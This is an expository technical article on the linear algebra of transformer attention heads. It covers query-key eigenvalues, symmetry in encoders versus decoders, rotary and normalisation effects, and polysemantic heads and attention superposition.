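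Replacing the position embeddings or the output of the first attention layer with their averages hardly changed this behaviour. Migliarini therefore computed a token table from the embeddings plus the output of the first feed-forward layer. In this table, the top ten sources for "red" are other colours, not "Red" or "RED". The average score peaks at a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the two vectors, although few pairs of tokens are that similar. The symmetric part of the query-key matrix alone reproduces the pattern.

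Migliarini then reported that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues of S were negative, and proposed that negative eigenvalues cause the self-suppression. O'Desky points out that S has 128 nonzero eigenvalues and that the 33 are the negative ones among the 64 largest in magnitude. In every head of GPT-2 small, including heads that match identical tokens, S has 64 negative eigenvalues. The nearly even split among the largest suggests that the positive and negative eigenvalues are similar in magnitude, and is not evidence that suppression is unusually strong.

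Negative eigenvalues are still necessary for this behaviour. Suppose "cat" has vector x and "dog" has vector y, and each gives the other a higher score than it gives itself:

x^T M x < x^T M y and y^T M y < y^T M x.

Adding the two inequalities and moving everything to the left gives (x − y)^T M (x − y) < 0. The left side is a self-score, so it depends only on S, and it can be negative only if S has a negative eigenvalue. Almost every head has one, but this head is distinctive because the differences between words in a category lie mainly along directions with negative eigenvalues.

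A two-dimensional head can score another word in the same category above the word itself. Let M be diagonal with entries 2 and −2, and give "cat" the vector (1, 0.5) and "dog" the vector (1, −0.5). The first coordinate represents the category and the second distinguishes its members. Each word's score with itself is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and its score with the other word is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Swapping the diagonal entries keeps the eigenvalues the same but changes these scores to −1.5 and −2.5, so each word now scores higher with itself. Eigenvalues therefore cannot identify a self-avoiding head unless we also know how the token vectors lie relative to the eigenvectors.

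Migliarini tested the sizes of the eigenvalues by multiplying all the negative ones by 1.1, 0 or −0.5 and recomputing the token table. Smaller factors raised the self-scores, as they would in any head, because (p_r^T x)² is never negative. The scores within categories stayed high, which is more informative because it means the head represents the category largely in other directions. However, the test changed only a table computed from S, not the attention of the running model.

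### What training changes

A head's construction determines its number of negative eigenvalues, but their sizes depend on training. O'Desky compares trained heads with random ones by the symmetric part's share of the squared norm, ‖S‖²/‖M‖². For random weights, this share averages 1/2 + 1/(2 d_model). Between 76% and 99% of trained heads exceed that average, depending on the model. All fourteen models predict the next token, so this tendency toward symmetry doesn't require training with bidirectional attention.

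O'Desky describes a head in more detail by scaling M so that ‖M‖² = 1 and dividing this total into four shares, which form the head's profile. Let λ⁺ be the list of positive eigenvalues of S and λ⁻ the list of absolute values of the negative ones, both in decreasing order.

| Share | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| a | ‖T‖² | The antisymmetric part |
| b | 2 Σ_r λ⁺_r λ⁻_r | Positive and negative eigenvalues that balance each other |
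| c | The sum of (λ⁺_r − λ⁻_r)² where λ⁺_r is larger | A positive surplus |
| d | The same sum where λ⁻_r is larger | A negative surplus |

The rank-one example with eigenvalues 0.8 and −0.2 has the profile (0.32, 0.32, 0.36, 0). Every rank-one matrix has a = b and at most one kind of surplus.

The profiles of trained heads also cluster near this family in thirteen of the fourteen models, all but OPT-350m. This clustering can't be due to low effective rank, because a typical head has dozens of strong components. The profile is therefore a poor guide to effective rank.

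O'Desky has a partial explanation. The two lists of eigenvalues are nearly proportional in most heads, with a median relative error of 13%. If one list were an exact multiple of the other, it would be everywhere larger or everywhere smaller, so c or d would be zero. O'Desky also proves that this holds in the limit for large random lists drawn from the same distribution up to scale. The proof doesn't explain why trained heads have nearly proportional lists, or why a and b are so similar. Random query-key matrices already cluster at (½, ½, 0, 0), which belongs to the rank-one family, so training seems to move heads along the family more than towards it.

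The direction of this movement varies between models. O'Desky counts a head as balanced if the surpluses make up at most 2% of ‖S‖². Across all models, 57.4% of heads have mainly a positive surplus, 28.5% are balanced and 14.1% have mainly a negative surplus. The negative group makes up 29.2% of heads in GPT-2 small and 0.3% in OPT-350m. The eigenvalues of S add up to d_model times the average self-score of a random unit vector, so a head with a clear negative surplus would typically give random vectors negative self-scores. Real token vectors aren't random, so their self-scores need to be tested separately.

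Several other regularities have no explanation. The eigenvalues of S form two humps, one on each side of zero. Gamma distributions fit the humps well, but lognormal and Weibull distributions fit about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence about the cause. The typical size of the eigenvalues of T is close to the geometric mean of the typical positive and negative sizes in S. This relation is exact for rank-one matrices, but it also holds approximately in heads that are far from rank one. O'Desky also reports correlations of 0.986 to 0.997 between the sorted eigenvalue sizes in S and in T, but sorted lists with similar distributions always correlate strongly. O'Desky leaves open whether these patterns come from the factored weights, the optimiser, the training data or a combination.

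Any invertible change of coordinates in the residual stream preserves the even split of signs, but stretching the stream can change the shares and the order of the singular components.

### Symmetry in whole layers

Saponati and colleagues ask whether the training task determines how symmetric attention becomes. They compare encoders, such as BERT, which predict hidden words using the text on both sides, with decoders, such as GPT-2, which predict each token from earlier ones. Their two measures apply to the matrix of a whole layer, which is the sum of the query-key matrices of its heads. The symmetry score is

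s = 2 (‖S‖² − ‖T‖²) / ‖M‖²,

where M, S and T now refer to the summed matrix. With this formula, a symmetric matrix would score 2, although Saponati and colleagues say that the maximum is 1. The factor of 2 makes no difference to comparisons between models, but it affects what a score means. BERT-base's score of 0.51 corresponds to a symmetric share of 63% with the factor and 76% without it.

The directionality score compares unusually large rows and columns:

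d = (r − c) / (r + c).

Here r is the sum of the lengths of all rows whose length exceeds the mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, and c is the same sum for columns. A negative score means that large columns dominate. Since M multiplies the query vector from the left and the source vector from the right, a large column gives one coordinate of the source a strong influence on the scores. These are the median scores across the layers of some of the models:

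| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | Encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Most encoders are clearly more symmetric than the decoders, but ModernBERT scores about the same as GPT-2. The decoders that score between 0.00 and 0.03 all use grouped-query attention, so their low scores may come more from shared keys than from the training task. Directionality differs less consistently between encoders and decoders. The most negative score, −0.79, belongs to a very small BERT, and LLaMA 3 8B appears twice in the results, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

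A large column also doesn't necessarily affect attention. If a coordinate has the same value at every source, its column adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. Rotating the residual stream can remove column dominance without changing the symmetry score or what the model computes.

Saponati and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of the task by training 12-layer models of the same design as encoders and as decoders. The encoders became more symmetric during training, especially in later layers, and the decoders became more directional. This happened with all three datasets, though the differences in directionality were smaller on some.

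### Why the training task might matter

Their explanation starts from the gradient. The derivative of the score x_i^T M x_j with respect to M is the rank-one matrix x_i x_j^T, so the gradient of the loss is

Σ_i Σ_j β_ij x_i x_j^T,

where β_ij is the effect of that score on the loss. When two positions each help to predict the other, the pair contributes β_ij x_i x_j^T + β_ji x_j x_i^T. If β_ij and β_ji are equal, this sum is symmetric. In a decoder, only the later position attends to the earlier one, so the second term is missing.

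The argument is plausible, but it relies on several simplifications. Saponati and colleagues leave out the softmax, layer normalisation and biases, and they assume β_ij and β_ji are approximately equal. In practice, an encoder predicts only the hidden tokens, so both terms occur only if both tokens are hidden. Saponati and colleagues estimate this applies to about 25% of updates, but at the 15% masking rate they used in their training runs, the share would be about 15%.

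Training also updates W_Q and W_K rather than their product M. If G is the gradient with respect to M, a small step changes M in proportion to W_Q^T W_Q G + G W_K^T W_K. Even if G is symmetric, this change is generally symmetric only if W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K are equal.

A more serious problem with the argument for column dominance is that its assumptions favour a few large rows instead. Saponati and colleagues consider a token that serves as context for many others. They assume that the vectors of the predicted tokens vary more in some coordinates than in others, while the context token's vector varies equally in all of them. Suppose there are two coordinates, and the expected squared entries are 3.6 and 0.4 for the combined vector of the predicted tokens and 1 and 1 for the context vector. The update is the outer product of these vectors, so its columns both have an expected squared length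 of 4, while its rows have 7.2 and 0.8. The columns are longer than the second row, as the proof states, but the first row is longer than either column.

The proof also assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than as the token being predicted. A decoder's training task doesn't guarantee this, because every pair of positions adds one use of each kind, so the totals are equal. The measured column dominance in decoders may be real, but it needs another explanation.

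### Starting with symmetric matrices

If encoders tend towards symmetry, starting with symmetric matrices might save training time. Saponati and colleagues tested this by setting W_K equal to W_Q at the start and then training both freely. They measured the speed-up as the share of training epochs that the symmetrically initialized model saved in reaching the standard model's final loss.

| Layers | Dataset | Final loss, standard | Final loss, symmetric start | Speed-up |
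|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The benefit is much smaller in the deeper model and disappears on Jigsaw, the smallest dataset. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but stayed more symmetric than those with a standard initialization.

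It is unclear whether symmetry caused the gains, because setting W_K equal to W_Q also makes every nonzero eigenvalue positive, the exception to O'Desky's theorem. Each head then starts with a bias toward vectors similar to the query, which may itself be useful. To separate the two effects, one could set W_K = D W_Q, where D is a diagonal matrix with equal numbers of 1 and −1 in each head's block. The query-key matrices would still be symmetric, but half of their nonzero eigenvalues would be negative.

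### When a layer's score misrepresents its heads

The symmetry score of a layer can differ greatly from those of its heads. Suppose one head has the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and another has the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The first attends from tokens with property A to tokens with property B, and the second attends from B to A. For each head, S and T have the same size, so the symmetry score is 0. The sum of the two matrices has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it is symmetric, even though each head attends in only one direction and the two can move different information.

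The reverse can also happen. Let the two heads have the following matrices:

- Head 1 has rows (3, 1) and (−1, 3).
- Head 2 has rows (−3, 1) and (−1, −3).

In each head, the symmetric part accounts for 18 of the 20 units of squared Frobenius norm. When the two heads are added, their symmetric parts cancel, leaving an antisymmetric matrix with rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0).

The algebra shows how much of a layer's score comes from such combinations. For any matrix, ‖S‖² − ‖T‖² equals the trace of M², the sum of its diagonal entries. If M is a sum over heads, this becomes

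Σ_h Σ_g trace(W_QK^h W_QK^g).

For the 12 heads of a BERT-base layer, the double sum has 144 terms. Twelve of them each describe a single head, and the other 132 each depend on how two different heads relate. These 132 terms would tend to cancel if the heads' matrices were unrelated, but heads that learn from the same text may be related.

The gradient argument would apply to each head separately, so tests of it should also measure single heads. O'Desky measured them only in decoders, where most heads lean slightly towards symmetry. Computing ‖S‖²/‖M‖² for each head of BERT-base would show whether its layers score highly because their heads are symmetric or because different heads attend in opposite directions.

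## Do position encodings and normalisation break the bilinear reading?

The form x_i^T W_QK^h x_j leaves out position, biases and normalisation, but real models have some or all of these. With most of these additions, each head's score is still a single bilinear form, though in slightly different vectors. There are two exceptions. Rotary position encoding replaces the single form with one for each distance between tokens, and normalising the queries and keys makes the score depend on more than the product of the two projection matrices.

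### Added position vectors

GPT-2 and the original Transformer add a position vector p_i to the token embedding e_i before the first layer. Writing W for the query-key matrix of a first-layer head, and ignoring layer normalisation, the score becomes

s_ij = e_i^T W e_j + e_i^T W p_j + p_i^T W e_j + p_i^T W p_j.

The content-content term is the token table. The content-position term can give a query token higher scores with certain source positions, such as the start of the text, and the position-content term can give a query position higher scores with certain source tokens. The position-position term is the same for every text. All four terms depend on the source, so none of them cancels in the softmax. They also share one matrix, so a head with 64 dimensions has to represent both content and position within those 64 dimensions.

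The position-position term can produce a previous-token head by itself. The original Transformer's position vectors consist of pairs (cos iθ, sin iθ), one for each of many angles θ. If W rotates each pair by its angle θ, the term is a sum of cosines of (i − j − 1)θ, and every cosine reaches its maximum at j = i − 1. In later layers, the position and content terms are harder to separate because earlier layers have mixed position with content.

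### Biases and distance penalties

A key bias b_K cancels in the softmax, as shown earlier, but a query bias b_Q adds the key-only term b_Q^T W_K x_j. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) adds a separately learned term of this kind and interprets it as a gate that multiplies each source's weight, before normalisation, by a factor that is the same for every query. After training, the term approximated the average score that each source received. A researcher who reads only W_QK can therefore miss a head's general preference for some sources over others.

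We can restore a pure bilinear form by appending a 1 to every residual stream vector and adding the biases b_Q and b_K to the projections as extra columns. The new matrix has d_model + 1 rows and columns, and its rank is still at most d_head. O'Desky uses the same method to absorb added position vectors.

BLOOM, one of the model families O'Desky examined, uses ALiBi (attention with linear biases). ALiBi subtracts μ(i − j) from the score after the division by √d_head, with a fixed μ for each head. The penalty doesn't involve the residual stream, so the bilinear form stays the same at every distance. With μ = 0.1, a source 30 tokens further away needs a score 3 higher before the penalty to get the same weight. Because the term −μi is the same for all sources, ALiBi is equivalent to adding μj, a fixed preference for later positions.

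### Rotary encoding gives one form per distance

Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral use rotary position encoding. It divides each query and key into d_head/2 pairs of coordinates and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, it rotates pair t by the angle iθ_t. With the standard settings, θ_t falls from 1 radian per token for the fastest pair to about 1/10,000 for the slowest. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends only on the difference between their angles:

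s_ij = x_i^T (W_Q^h)^T R(Δ) W_K^h x_j, with Δ = j − i,

where R(Δ) rotates pair t by Δθ_t. The previous token has Δ = −1. The head now has a query-key matrix for every Δ, and the usual W_QK^h is the one for Δ = 0.

Much of the rank argument still holds. R(Δ) is an invertible d_head × d_head matrix, so each member of the family has rank at most d_head. If W_Q^h has linearly independent rows, (W_Q^h)^T R(Δ) sends no nonzero key to zero, so for every Δ the matrix sends a source vector z to zero exactly when W_K^h z = 0. By the same argument, if W_K^h has linearly independent rows, all members have the same query-side null space. The score table for a whole text also has rank at most d_head, because its entries are dot products of rotated queries and keys with d_head components.

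To see what changes with distance, let a_t and a'_t be the two rows of W_Q^h that produce pair t of the query, and c_t and c'_t the corresponding rows of W_K^h. Multiplying out the rotation gives

(W_Q^h)^T R(Δ) W_K^h = Σ_t [cos(Δθ_t) C_t + sin(Δθ_t) E_t],

C_t = a_t^T c_t + a'_t^T c'_t, and E_t = a'_t^T c_t − a_t^T c'_t.

Both C_t and E_t are sums of two outer products, so each has rank at most 2. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) writes the score as the same kind of sum. For d_head = 128, every matrix in the family is a linear combination of the same 128 fixed matrices, and the distance only sets the coefficients. At Δ = 0 every sine is zero, so W_QK^h is the sum of the cosine matrices.

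For example, suppose a head has a single coordinate pair, with d_model = d_head = 2, and its query and key projections are both the identity. The pair rotates by 90 degrees per token, and the receiving vector is (2, 1).

| Δ | Rows of the matrix | Score of source (2, 1) | Score of source (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| −1 | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| −2 | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | −5 | 0 |

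One token back, the head scores sources by how well they match the receiving vector turned by 90 degrees, and two tokens back it gives a negative score to the vector that it would match at Δ = 0. For a given query, a rotary head ranks sources along a different direction at each distance, instead of the single direction a plain head uses, so two identical source vectors can get different scores.

With rotary encoding, a component shared by all source tokens can affect attention, whereas without rotation it would cancel in the softmax. The key bias, which *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* showed to be redundant in a plain head, adds q_i^T R(Δ) b_K to the score, and this term varies with distance. The query and key biases together add b_Q^T R(Δ) b_K, a preference for certain distances that doesn't depend on the text. The first Qwen models combined rotary encoding with biases on queries,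 keys and values. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives better extrapolation as the reason for these biases, but doesn't specify which of the three helps. Subtracting the mean embedding from the key side of a token table is harmless in a plain head, but with rotary encoding it can discard a real preference for certain distances.

Symmetry also depends on distance. In the example, the matrix is symmetric at Δ = 0 and antisymmetric at Δ = −1. O'Desky's measurements on Mistral apply only to Δ = 0. However, the even split between positive and negative eigenvalues holds at every distance, because R(Δ) W_K^h has the same row span as W_K^h.

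### Which frequencies do trained heads use?

For a head that relies on slow pairs, W_QK^h remains a good description over long distances. In a head with 64 pairs, 11 turn by less than half a radian over 1,000 tokens when the base that sets the θ_t has its standard value of 10,000. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, which slows the rotation and raises the number of such pairs to 26.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, measured the average length of each rotated pair of coordinates in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B. A pair can contribute at most the product of its query and key lengths to a score. The slowest-rotating pairs were the longest on average in every layer, and fast pairs mattered most in the first and last layers. Two first-layer heads stood out for their fast pairs. One attends from each token to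 itself and the other to the previous token, regardless of content.

The mechanism resembles a construction that Barbero and colleagues analyse mathematically. Every position has the same key, and the query is that key rotated back by one step. Rotary encoding aligns the two exactly when the source is one token back. Fast pairs are suited to finding the previous token because the alignment is much worse one token further away. A head without position encoding can't find the previous token in general, since a repeated token gives several sources the same key.

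The same analysis shows that rotary encoding does not necessarily make scores decay with distance, although this is a common justification for it. Scores tend to decay if queries and keys are identical constant vectors. But for independent Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. And for any nonzero query and any distance, some key has its highest score at that distance.

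A single head can also mix the two uses. In Gemma 7B, one head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues attribute the first behaviour to fast pairs and the second to a band of slow ones. Someone who read only the matrix at Δ = 0 would miss the requirement that the apostrophe be the previous token.

Slowly rotating pairs still drift over long texts. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text but barely changed on a second dataset (6.443 and 6.442). Pairs that don't rotate are also easier to interpret because they contribute the same bilinear form at every distance. Pythia leaves three quarters of each head's coordinates unrotated.

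In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) classify heads by swapping blocks of the input. A head behaves positionally if its attention stays at the same places, and symbolically if its attention follows the moved text. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if its attention is uniform. When Gemma 2 2B was given 256 statements about people's favourite colours, its symbolic heads relied on slowly rotating pairs and its positional heads on moderately fast ones.

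Heads that used the fastest pairs spread their attention almost uniformly, which seems to conflict with the sharp positional heads in Gemma 7B. The measurement may explain part of the difference, because Urrutia and colleagues average attention over blocks of tokens, which would hide a pattern that changes from one token to the next.

### Finding positional heads in the weights

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* measures how strongly a head's form can vary with distance. It subtracts W_QK^h from the head's matrix at distances of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, and averages the squared size of the difference relative to that of W_QK^h. In four rotary models, heads with low values tended to be induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This fits, since an induction head has to find a matching token at any distance.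 The paper calls a low value necessary for induction, but a correlation can't establish that. In Mistral 7B, the ten strongest induction heads are spread over the lowest 30% of values. A high value shows only that the weights allow position to matter, because the vectors in real text may have little component in the directions where the form varies.

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) removed the sine matrices E_t from individual heads, which makes a head's score the same at Δ and −Δ. Removing them from the strongest previous-token head in Pythia 410M raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. Removing them from a head in the middle of Llama 3 8B raised it from 0.30 to 0.91, but for at least 92% of heads in the three rotary models, the loss changed by less than 0.01. A few trained heads therefore need the sine matrices, though a model can learn to do without them. Small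 models trained with a penalty on these matrices still formed previous-token heads, but took about 1.4 times as long to learn the task.

Li also trained rotary models with a penalty on the antisymmetric part of W_QK^h. Their previous-token heads had an almost perfectly symmetric matrix at Δ = 0 but still attended to the previous token, because the penalty didn't affect the sine matrices. So a symmetric W_QK^h is no evidence that a rotary head treats both directions alike.

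### Layer normalisation

Before the projections, most models normalise each residual stream vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean and Γ the diagonal matrix of gains. Leaving out the learned bias, the score is

s_ij = x_i^T [C Γ W_QK^h Γ C] x_j / (σ_i σ_j).

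The matrix in brackets is fixed and has rank at most d_head. The learned bias passes through the projections and adds to b_Q and b_K, so it can create a term that depends only on the key, even in a model whose projections have no biases. RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm used in many recent models, omits the centring matrix C and divides by the root mean square of the entries. For models with additive position encodings, Li folded the gains and the centring into the matrix and reproduced the models' scores to within 10^−4.

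The divisor σ_i is the same for all sources, so it only makes the query's attention sharper or flatter. The divisor σ_j differs between sources and can change their order. Suppose source A has a score of 3 and source B a score of 2. If an earlier layer adds to A a large vector that lies in the head's null space but doubles A's σ_j, A's score falls to 1.5, below B's.

Researchers who split a score into features handle this by fixing the divisors at their values on the text in question, or by replacing the normalisation with a linear approximation, as Kamath and colleagues do. With fixed divisors, the terms sum exactly to the score on that text, and the divisors scale every term of a score by the same factor. Predictions based on the split may still be wrong when someone removes a large feature, because removing it also changes the divisor.

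### Query-key normalisation

Some recent models also normalise the queries and keys inside each head. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of 40 technical reports, Qwen3 dropped the earlier query, key and value biases and introduced this normalisation to stabilise training. *ViT-5* (2026) lists Gemma 3 as another example. With the formula in *DNT* (2025), and without biases, the score is

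s_ij = d_head × x_i^T (W_Q^h)^T Γ W_K^h x_j / (‖W_Q^h x_i‖ ‖W_K^h x_j‖),

where Γ now contains the products of the learned query and key gains. Rotary encoding preserves lengths, so rotating the vectors after this step doesn't change the divisors.

As with layer normalisation, the query's divisor acts as a temperature and the key's divisor can reorder the sources. For the query (1, 0), the key (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 and the key (2, 0) has a dot product of 2. Dividing by the vectors' lengths changes these to 0.71 and 1, so the second key now scores higher.

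The null spaces remain, since a source vector with W_K^h z = 0 still has no effect on the key. But the product of the two projections no longer determines the scores, so two heads with the same W_QK^h can attend differently. Remixing the coordinates within a head leaves W_QK^h unchanged, but it changes the lengths of queries and keys unless the remix is a rotation or reflection. The gains further restrict which remixes preserve the scores, because they act on individual coordinates. A researcher therefore has to keep W_Q^h and W_K^h separate. Making either matrix larger no longer sharpens attention, so the overall size of W_QK^h doesn't indicate how sharply the head attends.

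The normalisation also limits how sharply a head can attend. If all gains equal 1 and d_head is 64, a perfect match has a score of 8 after division by √d_head. With 1,000 keys in random directions, the matching key would get about 64% of the attention. Reaching the 98% calculated earlier for a score of 12 requires larger gains.

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, argue that normalising both vectors is too restrictive because queries lose control over how sharply they attend. They normalise only the keys. With this method, a small image classifier reached 73.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.6% for standard attention and 71.6% to 72.5% for three versions that normalise both. These differences are small and come from a small vision model, whereas the main reason for normalising both was stability in large models. Even among queries of the same length, one can attend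 more sharply than another if it aligns better with one key.

### The sum over heads

These changes affect the identity between the summed scores and the stacked projections differently:

| Departure | Sum of the heads' scores in a layer |
|---|---|
| Added position vectors | One fixed matrix |
| Biases | One fixed matrix, acting on vectors with an extra 1 |
| ALiBi | One fixed matrix, minus a penalty proportional to distance |
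| Rotary encoding | One fixed matrix for each distance |
| Layer normalisation | One fixed matrix (plus bias terms), with the result divided by σ_i σ_j |
| Query-key normalisation in each head | No fixed matrix |

Layer normalisation keeps the identity because all heads read the same normalised vectors, so σ_i and σ_j are common factors. With query-key normalisation, head h has its own divisors, and the sum is

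d_head × x_i^T [Σ_h (W_Q^h)^T Γ^h W_K^h / (‖W_Q^h x_i‖ ‖W_K^h x_j‖)] x_j.

The matrix in brackets gives each head a weight that depends on both tokens. A source token with a long key in one head and a short key in another changes the relative weights of those heads, so we can't calculate the matrix from the model's parameters alone. OLMo 2 instead normalises the stacked queries and the stacked keys of all heads together, before splitting them into heads. The divisors are then common to all heads again, so the sum comes from one fixed matrix up to those factors.

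## Is a single head the right unit to interpret?

Studying heads one at a time is natural because a layer computes one table of scores per head, whatever position encoding or normalisation it uses. It can mislead, though, because one head may perform several unrelated functions, and several heads may share one function. Summing the heads' bilinear forms solves neither problem, because the sum loses each head's separate softmax and OV circuit.

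### Why researchers start with heads

The model's architecture already divides attention into heads. Each head has its own softmax, so sources compete for attention only within a head. Finding the heads takes no training or dictionary, and the theorem by Tran and colleagues shows that, at least without position encodings, the division is rarely arbitrary. Ablating a head is also well defined. It means replacing the head's output with zero or an average while leaving the other heads' weights unchanged.

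Interpreting individual heads has produced results. *HydraHead* (2026), which proposes an architecture based on differences between heads, cites earlier work that found 26 heads, in seven classes, responsible for name completion in GPT-2 small. It also cites a study that identified heads specialised in position, syntax and rare words, and removed most of the others with almost no loss of quality.

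Even a well-defined ablation can be hard to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once. The resulting damage shows that the head matters but doesn't identify what it does.

### One head with several purposes

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text. It displays where a head attends, groups similar queries, keys and outputs, and splits scores into pairs of features. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, including an early head that researchers had previously studied because it helps measure the width of a line of text. On broad data, this head does three things:

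- It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, which is the behaviour already known.
- It attends between the two tokens of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- It attends between the parts of a long word, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

Luger and colleagues checked whether the three behaviours also differ inside the head. They took the token pairs with the largest outputs and projected their queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions of greatest variance. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. The researchers treat these clusters as a source of hypotheses, because high-variance directions need not affect the scores. Even a behaviour that seems obvious can have unexpected limits. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

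Researchers call a head with several purposes polysemantic, the same term they use for neurons. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish its purposes. A head can keep unrelated purposes separate by itself because it can write along up to d_head directions. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports a similar division in a GPT-2 small head that helps complete names. The head's strongest singular direction picks out the first token of the text, and another direction separates entities from actions.

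### What a narrow task leaves out

By contrast, the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku may have one general purpose that looks like several. None of the examples on which it is most active are multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it active in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. There too, it seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The key features in these cases are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but W_K^h maps them to similar keys, which supports the idea of a single purpose. Luger and colleagues lean towards this view but have no description precise enough to test on every example.

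A third head shows that a narrow test can work well without explaining the head. The test used 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other. This happens because the head's projection weights reverse the sign of the similarity between a country and its own cities, which is 0.17 in the residual stream. After subtracting averages, a country's query has a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities.

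On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear, and some of the head's strongest examples do not involve places. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the score pairs an "Ivory Coast" feature with a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the weight to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But substituting each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 0.87.

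These are selected heads, so they do not show how common each kind is. Luger and colleagues also published a browsable version for every head in Gemma 3 1B but report no findings about those heads.

### How two heads can store three phrases

The second problem is harder to see, because each head may appear to do something it doesn't. Suppose a layer has to learn "keep … in mind", "keep … at bay" and "keep … under wraps" with two heads. When fully attending to "keep", head 1 adds 10 to the logit of "mind" and 7.1 to that of "bay", and head 2 adds 7.1 to the logit of "bay" and 10 to that of "wraps". Any remaining attention goes to a token that adds nothing.

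| Current token | Attention to "keep", head 1 | Attention to "keep", head 2 | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
| at | 0.71 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| under | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.1 | 10 |

The right word has the highest total score in every row. But after "at", head 1 on its own adds 7.1 to "mind" and only 5 to "bay", and head 2 adds the most to "wraps", so only the sum of the two heads stores "keep … at bay".

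This is an example of attention superposition, in which a layer serves more purposes than it has heads by spreading some of them over several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describe it in small one-layer Transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. Like the three phrases, the skip-trigrams shared a source token but needed different outputs. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

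Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a more abstract toy model. The researchers started with five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern A^f and OV matrix W_OV^f. Both were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. The target was the sum of the five features' outputs, followed by a function that sets negative values to zero. The model had to approximate this target with two heads. It received the five patterns and learned a pair of mixing weights m_f for each feature, which it used to combine both the patterns and the OV matrices. Multiplying out the two heads' outputs gives

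Σ_f Σ_g (m_f · m_g) Σ_j A_ij^f W_OV^g x_j.

The terms with f = g are the intended ones. The others move information from the places one feature attends to through the OV matrix of another, and they vanish only if the two features' pairs of mixing weights are perpendicular. Five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they were unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81.

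Training nevertheless arranged the five features in a regular pattern, much like those seen in earlier toy models where features shared neurons. Signs of superposition mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense, probably because the unwanted terms then disturb many more outputs. The model has no queries, keys or softmax, and its mixing weights can be negative. It therefore shows that features can share heads once the right patterns exist, but not that query-key matrices can produce those patterns.

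### Does limited rank cause the spreading?

A layer might do better by spreading a purpose over several heads if that purpose needs more directions than the rank bound allows a single head, or if many purposes compete for directions.

The rank bound holds even in a layer where every purpose has its own head, and it doesn't determine how many directions a purpose needs, so it doesn't imply that a purpose is spread across several heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* explains why dividing relations among small heads reduces interference, which is compatible with keeping each relation in one head.

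A single head can also confuse features when it has too few dimensions. Franco and colleagues gave a toy head with five dimensions up to ten pairs of features to detect. Most of its singular directions still matched one feature each, but the extra features mainly shared the weakest direction, and the head could mistake a feature from one pair for one from another.

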